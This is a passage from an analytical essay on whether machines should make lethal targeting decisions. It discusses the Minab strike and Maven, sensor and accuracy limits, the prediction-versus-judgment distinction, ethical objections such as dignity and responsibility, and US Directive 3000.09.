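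Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role in the strike on the school to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation, but its title overstates the findings. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

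Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify that target.

In none of these accounts did a program misidentify a school as a naval base. The alleged failure is that people relied on Maven for a check it was not designed to perform, which is close to complacency. CNN's account suggests almost the reverse, that the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. Both could be true if the warnings concerned only the age of the intelligence and staff relied on Maven to catch contradictions in it. Records of which warnings appeared, when and on whose screen would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

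The difference matters for premise 4. If commanders dismissed a correct warning, people were the weak part of the system, as Heller would expect. If staff relaxed because they thought the software was checking, removing them would have left nobody to check. In either case, a system that selected its own targets from the same database would have found that address listed as a valid military site.

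### Why more sensors leave a wrong label in place

A sensor network can locate a building to within a metre and still match it to the wrong database entry. The classic example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA was trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its former address. The bombs landed where the crews had aimed them and killed three people. The error was in identifying the building, so another satellite pass to confirm its coordinates would not have caught it.

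An aircraft's track lasts minutes and the computer keeps revising it, but the label on a building may stay the same for decades unless someone rechecks it. If just one listed site in 200 changes its use each year, about 34 of every 1,000 labels will be wrong after seven years and about 95 after 20. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were that old. Few of these sites will have become schools, but better sensors won't reduce the number of wrong labels until someone uses them to check whether the labels are still right.

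New images can help a great deal once someone checks a target. A week of video of the Minab compound would have shown children arriving. Some targeting experts now propose using software to compare target lists with public maps, which would also have revealed the error. Albergotti makes a strong argument for AI by pointing out that software can read far more than an analyst can, and that even a simple internet search could have prevented the attack.

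This use of automation also does not require letting a machine decide to kill. A program that can only remove targets from a list, or send them back to an analyst, cannot add a school to it. Its mistakes would cause delays and let some real targets go, which usually matters little when the target is a building. The same program would be harder to justify aboard a ship with five seconds left to stop a missile.

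### Published accuracy figures

The best-known test results for Maven are old. A 2024 Bloomberg story reported that it correctly recognised tanks about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy was below 30% in snow. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026, but described them more broadly as accuracy in identifying objects and in bad weather or poor visibility.

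Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so 60% is now a poor estimate of what the best software can do. The figure also doesn't measure how often strikes would hit the wrong target, because analysts reviewed Maven's labels before anyone attacked. Nor does it distinguish between missing a tank, which leaves the tank intact, and labelling a tractor as a tank, which could get a farmer killed.

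In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for finding missiles. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When they gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but behaved as if it were right 90% of the time. Simpson blamed the training data.

Newer programs should handle a change of angle better than that one did. Overconfidence in conditions the developers did not foresee is the more lasting problem. Sending only doubtful cases to a human reviewer would not have caught that program's errors, because it did not flag them as doubtful.

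Results from the front are mixed too. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting found "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. That is one company's experience. It is a better guide to how drones with small cameras perform against hidden targets than a test on clear photographs, but it cannot be compared directly with the Maven figures.

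### Drones that finish an attack alone

Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones, and the link often fails just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone's computer tracks that patch of the image and steers toward it, even if the pilot can no longer see anything. A 2024 Computer Weekly article, *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, describes Ukrainian start-ups making drones that can carry out an attack after losing their connection.

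Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The pilot still chose the targets, and these figures don't measure how often those choices were right.

A drone that only completes an attack is therefore weak evidence for letting machines decide to kill, since a person chose the target and approved the attack. However, the pilot loses the chance to change their mind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and in that time a civilian car may pull up beside the target or the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle.

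Sending a drone into an area to choose a vehicle or a soldier by itself is a much larger step than missile defence, and the hit rate is no evidence that it would choose well. Jamming gives commanders a practical reason to allow it, since a drone that must wait for permission is useless where no signal gets through. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on the place. A strip of front line that civilians left two years ago is more like the sea around a warship than a town is, because fewer civilians are at risk there.

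### When a person stops being a target

Unlike a missile, a soldier can surrender in a second by raising both hands, or be put out of the fight by a wound. The law protects people in both situations, but a heat-sensing camera may not distinguish someone lying unconscious from someone taking cover.

In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with the crew of a Ukrainian drone that was attacking him. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines and became a prisoner. A program trained to recognise Russian soldiers would have classified him correctly throughout, but the crew had to notice that identifying him as a Russian soldier was no longer enough to decide whether to attack him.

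Heller expects machines to learn such outward signs. They can probably already recognise raised hands in good light, or soon will. It is harder to interpret improvised gestures, a man who crawls because he is hurt, or a group in which one soldier surrenders while another keeps shooting. An enemy may also fake the signs. People misjudge these cases too, and a frightened soldier at close range may have much less time to look than an expendable drone.

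Better sensing helps more here than it did at Minab, because the evidence is in front of the camera and changes by the second. But the system has to keep checking for that evidence until it strikes, and be able to turn away. Terminal guidance that only tracks a patch of pixels doesn't check for that evidence and can't turn away.

### A fair comparison with human targeting

Advocates of automation can fairly say that most of the errors at Minab were human. Wes Bryant, formerly the Pentagon's senior adviser on precision warfare, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common during operations. Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, where a single crash can end a company's programme even if its cars are safer on average than human drivers.

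The comparison with cars helps show why errors in air strikes are hard to measure. When a car hits someone, the police, an insurer and usually a hospital record it, and researchers can divide the crashes by the miles driven. After an air strike, the attacker may never learn who was in the building. The Pentagon's report for 2025 counted 153 civilians killed in three strikes in Yemen, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Reed's office. Nobody can work out an error rate from that count without knowing how many other strikes hit the wrong target. One of the three strikes hit a fuel port that the Americans meant to hit, so the count measures harm to civilians rather than mistakes in choosing targets.

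Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment even for the strike on Minab. In that stage, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. A comparison would need reviews of this kind for ordinary strikes as well as notorious ones.

A fair test would give the same list of possible targets, the same intelligence and the same deadline to analysts working alone, software working alone, and analysts using the software. The list would include sites that had changed use, and the examiners would know the truth about every site on the list from evidence that none of the groups had. The examiners would count the protected sites that each group approved and the real targets that it rejected, then repeat the test with missing data and with an opponent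 trying to deceive the software.

The result of such a test would depend considerably on which analysts the software is compared with. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one by the time of the strike, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Software might easily do better than that arrangement but worse than a full team. Advocates can answer that real armies do cut staff, so the reduced team is the realistic comparison. But the same army would have to maintain the software and its database, and it could cut staff there too.

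The other choice is whether to count errors per target or in total. If software halves the error rate and commanders respond by striking three times as many targets, the number of wrongful attacks rises by 50%. Albergotti, who is sympathetic to automation, raises the same worry about errors at scale.

The test would also have to be large. To be 95% confident that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, examiners would need about 3,000 independent cases in a row without an error. American forces reportedly struck more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war with Iran, so the cases exist, but there is no reliable record of what was at each site when the missiles arrived.

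## What a decision to kill needs besides information

A machine that passed such a test would show only that it identifies targets accurately. Premise 5 is that this is enough, because a good picture of the situation supplies everything a decision to kill needs. Some critics answer that a commander must also decide how certain to be before firing, and that no picture of the situation can settle this. Others object to killing by machine even if machines make fewer mistakes than people.

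### Prediction and judgment

A forecast can put the chance of rain at 40%, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses a similar example to separate prediction from judgment, two parts of a decision that people usually make together. In *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay (2021) argue that as computers make prediction cheaper, judgment becomes more valuable.

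*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as "the specification of payoffs", meaning deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, estimating that an object approaching a port is 95% likely to be an attack drone is a prediction, while deciding how much worse it would be to kill a friendly pilot than to let a drone through is a judgment.

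This meaning of judgment is narrower than the usual one, which causes some confusion. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but would not let it decide in close ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge".

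Ramos's examples of judgment include telling whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call that a prediction, though a very hard one, and machines may get better at it. But a soldier given a perfectly calibrated estimate that the child was 30% likely to be planting a bomb would still have to decide whether that was enough to justify shooting.

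### How certain is certain enough

Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *L₁* the loss from attacking a harmless object and *L₂* the loss from letting a hostile one through. If the crew fires, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L₁*, because firing is a mistake only when the object is harmless. If the crew holds fire, the expected loss is *p* × *L₂*. Firing is the better choice when

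*p × L₂ > (1 − p) × L₁*

which rearranges to

*p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)*

Only the ratio of the two losses matters:

| How bad a wrongful attack is, compared with a missed threat | Certainty needed before firing | Decision at 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | about 9% | Fire |
| Equally bad | 50% | Fire |
| 10 times as bad | about 91% | Fire |
| 100 times as bad | about 99% | Hold fire |

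Two batteries with the same picture, each 95% certain that an object is hostile, could therefore make opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

Sensors can help estimate parts of the ratio, but no sensor measures it. If the object might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, and a drone that got through would kill 20, counting lives gives a ratio of 10 to 1. If it might be a friendly jet with a crew of two, the ratio is 1 to 10, and by that count the crew deciding whether to fire should do so even if the object is only 10% likely to be hostile. Many people would find that shocking, perhaps because they think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. A commander might also give more weight to the lives of the soldiers in the port than to those of foreign passengers, which is a moral choice, as is counting every life equally.

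A general instruction to be careful doesn't settle whether to fire. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a choice between a risky action and a safe one, which has the same result whatever the facts are. Neither choice in air defence is safe in this sense, since holding fire kills people if the object is hostile.

The formula holds even if the interceptor might miss, as long as it is equally likely to hit either kind of object. If it is twice as likely to hit an airliner as a manoeuvring missile, a ratio of 10 to 1 effectively becomes 20 to 1. The threshold rises from 91% to just over 95%, so a crew that is 95% certain should now hold fire. The formula also assumes that the crew must either fire now or never fire. A crew that can wait ten seconds for better evidence may be right to wait even when *p* is above the threshold.

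Advocates of automation can fairly reply that better sensing makes the ratio matter less. If a network could assign almost every object a probability above 99.9% or below 1%, commanders with ratios anywhere from 1:50 to 900:1 would make the same decisions about those objects. Sensing may already be nearly that good for a missile diving at a warship. But in most of the shootdowns described so far, the object's identity was doubtful, and a displayed probability can be wrong.

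### Setting the ratio in advance

Commanders could choose the ratio before the battle and give it to the machine along with the other rules, as the philosopher Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* on the Blog of the APA. Riesen suggests that an international body could set a tolerance level for the share of civilians among those killed in a given type of attack, as engineers do for a technology's reliability. Finding out whether a weapon can apply such judgments reliably requires testing, because philosophical argument can't settle it.

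Goldfarb and Lindsay agree that one human judgment can govern many cases if people can define precisely when it applies. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, but the treatment of diabetes or depression depends on the patient. They add that automation is risky when the data are poor, even if the goal is clear, and give targeting errors as an example.

A ratio chosen in advance has advantages over one that exists only in a crew's heads. Lawyers and allies can examine it, every battery can use the same one, and it will not change because the crew lost friends that morning. Premise 5 is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version, that the picture and a set of instructions might be enough together, is much more plausible.

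The weaker version depends on the instructions covering the cases that arise. In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan to defect, staying low for part of the way to avoid radar. A machine could have correctly identified the aircraft as a Soviet fighter and still been wrong to shoot it down.

A hijacked airliner is harder still, because the aircraft is a threat and most of the people aboard are innocent. The formula has one loss for a harmless object and another for a hostile one, and the airliner fits neither category. In 2005 Germany passed a law for this situation, which let the defence minister order the air force to shoot the aircraft down. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects in order to save others.

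The ratio can also change while the machine is running. If two governments agree to a ceasefire at noon, a mistaken shot at five past might restart the war, so *L₁* is now much larger. A commander can send a new ratio if the radio link works, but the enemy may have jammed it, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting a machine that can act alone.

Programmers can add each of these cases once someone has thought of it, but ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 combinations. The machine could instead refer unfamiliar cases to a person. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, doubts that this would work, because a machine that cannot make ethical judgments reliably cannot reliably tell when its judgments are doubtful. That seems too strong, since a new clerk can often tell that a form is unusual without knowing how to process it. But Belenko's jet might not have looked unusual, because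 a low, fast aircraft that answers no calls also looks like an attack.

A crew watching the same radar would not have known about the defection either, but they could have taken a phone call from someone who did and understood at once why it mattered, even if no procedure mentioned defectors. The value of this flexibility depends on how often such cases occur. Over a strip of sea where missiles are arriving every minute, it may not justify the time it takes.

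### Dignity and respect

Some critics would object to automated killing even if the instructions were excellent. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on weapons that choose their own targets. He wrote in his report that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power of life and death over people (quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). When he presented the report, he said that taking any human life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation" (UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that nobody may take a life without an informed and considered human decision about that life.

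The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Killing a person, even a legitimate target, is disrespectful unless someone has considered that person's life and judged the killing justified.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it has no understanding of what a life is worth.
3. When a machine selects the target, no human does it either.
4. Therefore killing people in this way is disrespectful, however accurate the machine is.

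Missiles and mines are a serious problem for this argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes that if these weapons are compatible with respect for the enemy, it is hard to see why a robot would not be. One could say that the officer who sends the robot decides to kill, and the robot is the tool.

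Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject the comparison. Older automatic weapons such as CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo at passing submarines, had a narrow task. The systems that worry them would look for people and objects that fit much broader criteria, so whoever launched one would know much less about what it would attack. They also argue that a soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone. The difference in breadth is a good reason to distinguish between a mine and a robot searching a town for targets, but it makes the wrong a matter of degree, so a machine with narrow criteria in a small area would be no worse than CAPTOR.

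Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet armies treat it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation varies between societies. Surveys show that many people regard sending a robot to kill as similarly contemptuous. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer". If people became used to them, the objection would lose much of its force. Sparrow also points out that the comparison with mines may instead make people less comfortable with mines.

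*Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in degrading conditions. An automated weapon that killed instantly might therefore be preferable even on grounds of dignity.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins agree that the usual versions of the objection fail and offer another. In their view, soldiers can be thought of as giving up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who do the same in return. A person can give up this right only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding the value of a life. So an enemy officer cannot pass the permission on to a machine, much as an accountant who may see a client's tax records may not send them to another firm. A gun doesn't raise this problem, because the soldier who fires it chooses the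 target.

This explains better than the simpler argument why a rifle and a robot might differ, but it relies on the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal rights to kill, which many philosophers reject. Skerker and colleagues don't expect to convince sceptics of that view, and mainly want to explain why so many people find killing by robots grotesque. They also leave open whether the wrong done to the soldier outweighs the lives a better weapon would save. One could also reply that soldiers could permit enemy officers to use machines, as a client can tell an accountant to hire help. They might well agree to that if the machines killed fewer of them by mistake.

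None of these arguments applies to shooting down a drone or missile that really is unmanned. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) makes a similar distinction, proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people but only restrict the rest. Owuamanam, a Jesuit scholastic who has worked in humanitarian aid, takes up Pope Leo XIV's call in May 2026 to "disarm" AI, and warns that autonomous weapons will do the most harm to people who can neither make them nor defend themselves against them.

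The idea of respect doesn't fit most air defence shootdowns well. The Patriot crew who killed the two men in the Tornado thought they were firing at a missile. Nobody considered whether those men should die, so letting a machine decide would not have removed any deliberation about them.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to find an objection that would apply to autonomous weapons but not to other uses of AI. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their central example. A sociopath joins an army that is fighting a just war. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, obeys every order and follows the laws of war, but the suffering he causes gives him no reason to hold back. Purves and colleagues expect readers to find it troubling to send such a man to war, and argue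 that deploying a machine is troubling in the same way:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or desires.
3. Therefore it is wrong to let a machine make these decisions.

They treat this as a strong reason against such weapons, which a large enough saving of lives could outweigh.

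The most natural reply is that many human soldiers kill out of fear or anger, or because their friends are watching, whereas a machine can't act for either right or wrong reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that this makes machines preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. On this view, only an idealised army would be preferable to machines.

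Dombrovszki disputes the first premise. Traditional just war theory requires right intention from the leaders who start a war, but it is doubtful that every soldier needs it too. If the commander's intention is enough, a machine can carry out a justified order without having an intention of its own. Dombrovszki adds that the argument would count against self-driving cars, which will occasionally have to choose whom to endanger. Purves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that cars seldom make such choices, while weapons are built to make them. More recently, Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that Purves and colleagues' argument is unsound.

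The sociopath example may also be persuasive for a reason that has little to do with motives. A commander would worry about what such a man might do when nobody was watching or when the rules didn't cover a situation. Readers probably share that worry, even though the example stipulates that he always follows the law. A machine tested in thousands of situations might be less worrying in this respect, or more worrying if it behaved unpredictably outside them. Phalanx has no reasons for firing at a missile, and few people think the sailors who switch it on are doing something wrong.

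### Who answers for a wrongful death

When Ramos learned that the platoon had fired at the wrong place, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could honestly say this about a sufficiently autonomous weapon. Simplified from Skerker and colleagues, who set the argument out in steps, it runs:

1. A state may wage war only if it can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths it causes.
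2. It could not justly blame the programmers or the commander for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon.
3. It could not blame the weapon.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. Therefore a state may not wage war with such weapons.

The second step is the most disputed. The argument for it is that the people who train a learning program may be unable to predict what it will do. They work in large teams, and another company may have reused their code without telling them. The commander usually knows even less about how the program works.

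Riesen replies that responsibility is shared among more people but doesn't disappear. A commander who uses a weapon in conditions it wasn't built for is to blame. If the weapon fails in the conditions it was built for, the blame falls on those who designed and tested it, or on a regulator that set the tolerance level too high. Riesen thinks this is an improvement, because young soldiers now carry most of the guilt for decisions that governments and companies should answer for. He argues that the burden of being culpable grows disproportionately with a person's share of the blame, so it is better to spread it, much as it is better for 100 people to each feel one unit of pain than for one person to feel 100.

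People who share the blame may take less care. Riesen accepts that this might make drone pilots kill more people unjustly, but says it can't affect how a machine behaves. Shared blame could still affect the engineers and officials who decide when the machine is ready. People were involved at every stage of the strike on the school in Minab, and it is still unclear who will answer for it.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone takes the blame either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone for the loss of the F/A-18. If a state may fight only when it can blame someone for each wrongful death, then deaths caused by honest human mistakes are a problem, as well as those caused by machines.

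A state could narrow the gap by naming an officer who accepts responsibility for a weapon's errors before anyone switches it on. Similarly, navies normally hold a captain responsible for a ship that runs aground, even if someone else was steering while the captain slept. Blaming the officer may be unfair, but the arrangement gives one person a strong reason to check the weapon and gives victims' families someone to question. It works less well if nobody knows why the weapon fired, because the officer then can't explain it to the families.

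### A machine that errs half as often

Suppose a machine makes half as many errors as a human crew, but nobody can explain the errors it does make. Should commanders use it?

The answer depends first on which errors have been halved. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure. For example, the crews might make 40 errors, of which 4 are wrongful attacks and 36 are missed threats, while the machine makes 20, of which 18 are wrongful attacks and 2 are missed threats. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the crews' errors add up to 76 units of loss and the machine's to 182, so the machine does more than twice as much harm despite making half as many errors. Even deciding which performs better requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

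The comparison most favorable to the machine assumes that it lets through no more threats than the crews do. Over ten years, the crews would wrongly shoot down 20 aircraft and the machine 10, each carrying two people. If the crews were chosen, 20 more people would therefore die.

Critics of autonomous weapons object that the errors of such systems are inherently unpredictable. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts this but asks of such distinctions, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would cause fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering.

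Heller also complains that critics don't make clear whether they reject any comparison between people and machines or only doubt that a machine will ever do better. In this example they have to choose, because someone who only doubts it should accept the machine. Schwarz and Renic do call the belief that machines will outperform soldiers morally "an article of faith", but they also describe a further objection, that it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. Anyone who holds that view has to explain what matters enough to justify losing 20 lives.

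One possible answer is Sparrow's suggestion that the right standard for protecting innocent people may be perfection. Soldiers who kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. This is convincing for deliberate or negligent killing, which soldiers can choose to avoid. It is much less convincing for honest mistakes, which most of the crews' 20 errors would be. A standard that allowed no honest mistakes would rule out the crews as well as the machine.

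Sparrow also questions the idea that civilians would consent to the safer weapon. People who must choose between dangerous robots and dangerous soldiers are choosing under duress, so their preference does little to justify either. This is a good argument when an army is attacking their region, but a weaker one when the weapon is defending them or when the people at risk are friendly pilots who need air defences to work.

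Those pilots would have good reason to prefer the machine if it reduced the risk for all of them, but it might not. Suppose a small ally's aircraft make up 5% of the flights. About one of the crews' 20 errors would then involve the ally. If eight of the machine's 10 errors did, the ally's risk would be eight times as high, while errors involving everyone else would fall from 19 to two. The ally could reasonably refuse to fly, even though the total had halved. This is close to Owuamanam's worry about who will bear the harm of automated force. Engineers might notice the pattern even if they couldn't explain it, but only after several of the ally's aircraft had been shot down.

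Explanations also help people prevent later errors. Suppose the crews start with two wrongful shootdowns a year, and investigators learn enough from each to cut the rate by 15% annually, while the machine continues to make one a year. By the sixth year the crews would be making fewer errors than the machine, and over ten years the totals would be nearly equal, at about 11 for the crews and 10 for the machine.

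Real crews may not improve that steadily, since new soldiers keep replacing experienced ones. Heller argues that machines can practise in far more situations than soldiers can, and that no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death. Developers can often reduce a program's errors by retraining it, even if they don't understand what caused them. Explanations of human error are often guesses too, including the "scenario fulfilment" that investigators suggested for Flight 655.

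The bigger difficulty is knowing that the machine will keep making half as many errors. Doctors prescribe some drugs they don't fully understand because trials have shown that patients do better with them, but an enemy will try to make the machine fail, and nobody does that to a drug. An enemy who discovered by accident that a certain manoeuvre made the machine fire at friendly jets could cause ten errors in a week, and the defenders would not know what to change. Heller argues that a state that wants to use the weapon must prove that it does at least as well as soldiers in that particular kind of fight. That will be much harder to prove for a new enemy or a new place if nobody can explain the weapon's errors, because its past results may be poor evidence of what it will do there.

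If the machine did keep its advantage, choosing the crews for air defence would be hard to justify. The dignity objection has little force when the crews and the machine would both be firing at what they had classified as missiles. A government could also partly answer the families by saying that it knew there would be mistakes and chose the system expected to make half as many.

The choice is harder if the same machine is picking out individual people on a street. A soldier watching someone through a sight can notice that the person is trying to surrender, or decide not to shoot someone the rules would allow him to kill. Heller argues that such mercy has unintended consequences that make war less humane overall, and that it comes with anger and bias. A machine that made half as many mistakes might still kill more people, because it would never spare a legitimate target. Counting its errors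 would leave out those deaths, and whether they weigh against the machine depends on how much the lives of enemy soldiers are worth.

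## What military doctrine and law require of human judgment

Governments and armed forces have written rules about how much of a decision to kill should stay with people. These rules let machines do more in some situations, mainly because of the kind of target, the time available and the chance for a person to intervene. Few of them mention the machine's situational awareness. If that were all a decision to kill needed, one would expect the rules to let machines do more as it improved.

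### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, probably contains the most detailed public rules. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify when people must exercise this judgment. They could do so when an operator approves a shot, or hours earlier, when a commander decides where to switch the weapon on. The requirement concerns the weapon's design, so a crew that has a veto but never thinks about using it has not clearly violated it. However, a separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

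In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the American government explained that human judgment meant people deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily controlling it manually. The phrase has been central to the American position in those talks, according to a commentary by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon kept it unchanged when it revised the directive in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

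The vague wording is defensible because the same phrase has to cover both Phalanx, which engages a missile five seconds from the ship, and a missile strike on a building that planners have studied for years. Any fixed amount of human review would be too much for one or too little for the other. But an inspector can't easily tell whether a particular crew has met a standard this flexible.

The directive also rules out very little. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft experiment with Kahn, was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

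### The exemption for air defence

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon can complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the places where it will operate later change substantially.

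Much of air defence is exempt from this process. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it and it attacks only materiel, meaning equipment, to protect an installation with people in it or a crewed ship or vehicle. The incoming attack must also be "time-critical" or involve so many weapons that it could overwhelm the defences. The directive relies on the Pentagon dictionary's definition of materiel, which is broad enough to include aircraft, so the exemption may well cover a system that fires at piloted bombers.

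This is close to the weak conclusion, that militaries should delegate in settings they can specify ahead of time. None of the conditions concerns the quality of the sensors. The directive's closest provision to an allowance for better networks is a 2023 change to its exemptions. The 2012 version exempted only the local defence of a base or the onboard defence of a ship or vehicle, and the 2023 version added "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere else. That extends the exemption to networked weapons but doesn't make it depend on how good the shared picture is.

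The exemption also depends on what the military intends to attack. Patriot's automatic mode in Iraq was intended for ballistic missiles, which fits the exemption's conditions well, but it destroyed an F/A-18.

It is hard to know how much the review has restrained anyone. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An official said in August 2023 that the process had started but would not give details. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration, according to the legislation database AGORA.

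### Testing duties and acceptable errors

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's testing rules, several of which address faults that contributed to past shootdowns. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour the designers did not anticipate. They must test again when the software changes. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its operating environment that call for more testing. Patriot went through such a change between the missile attacks of 1991 and the crowded sky of 2003. Displays must give "transparent feedback on system status", which the crew of the Gettysburg needed when their IFF failed.

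The directive defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean minimizing risk by never firing. Someone therefore still has to decide how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed threat. The directive requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no numbers.

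It also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software such as Maven, which helped to prepare the target lists for the strikes on Iran, seems to fall outside it as long as the software only recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date, and that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Such software would then need the testing that missiles now get.

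### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire and more harm to civilians. He added that an enemy might exploit a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident and get an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces.

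The deadline passed in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so parts of the 2023 version may be out of date. The memorandum's stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which Gallego quoted, suggests that any changes will favour speed.

### How air defenders already vary the freedom to fire

Directive 3000.09 mostly governs how the Pentagon builds and approves weapons. During an operation, commanders control air-defence fire in other ways, and they can change the controls several times a day. American and NATO forces use three settings, called weapons control status:

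| Status | What a unit may fire at | An unidentified object nearing the port |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | It may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only objects it has identified as hostile | It must first establish that the object is hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | It must wait for an attack or an order |

The "weapons free" status requires only a low level of certainty before firing, while "weapons tight" requires a high one. A commander can choose a different status for each kind of object. For example, a battery can be weapons free for ballistic missiles but weapons tight for aircraft.

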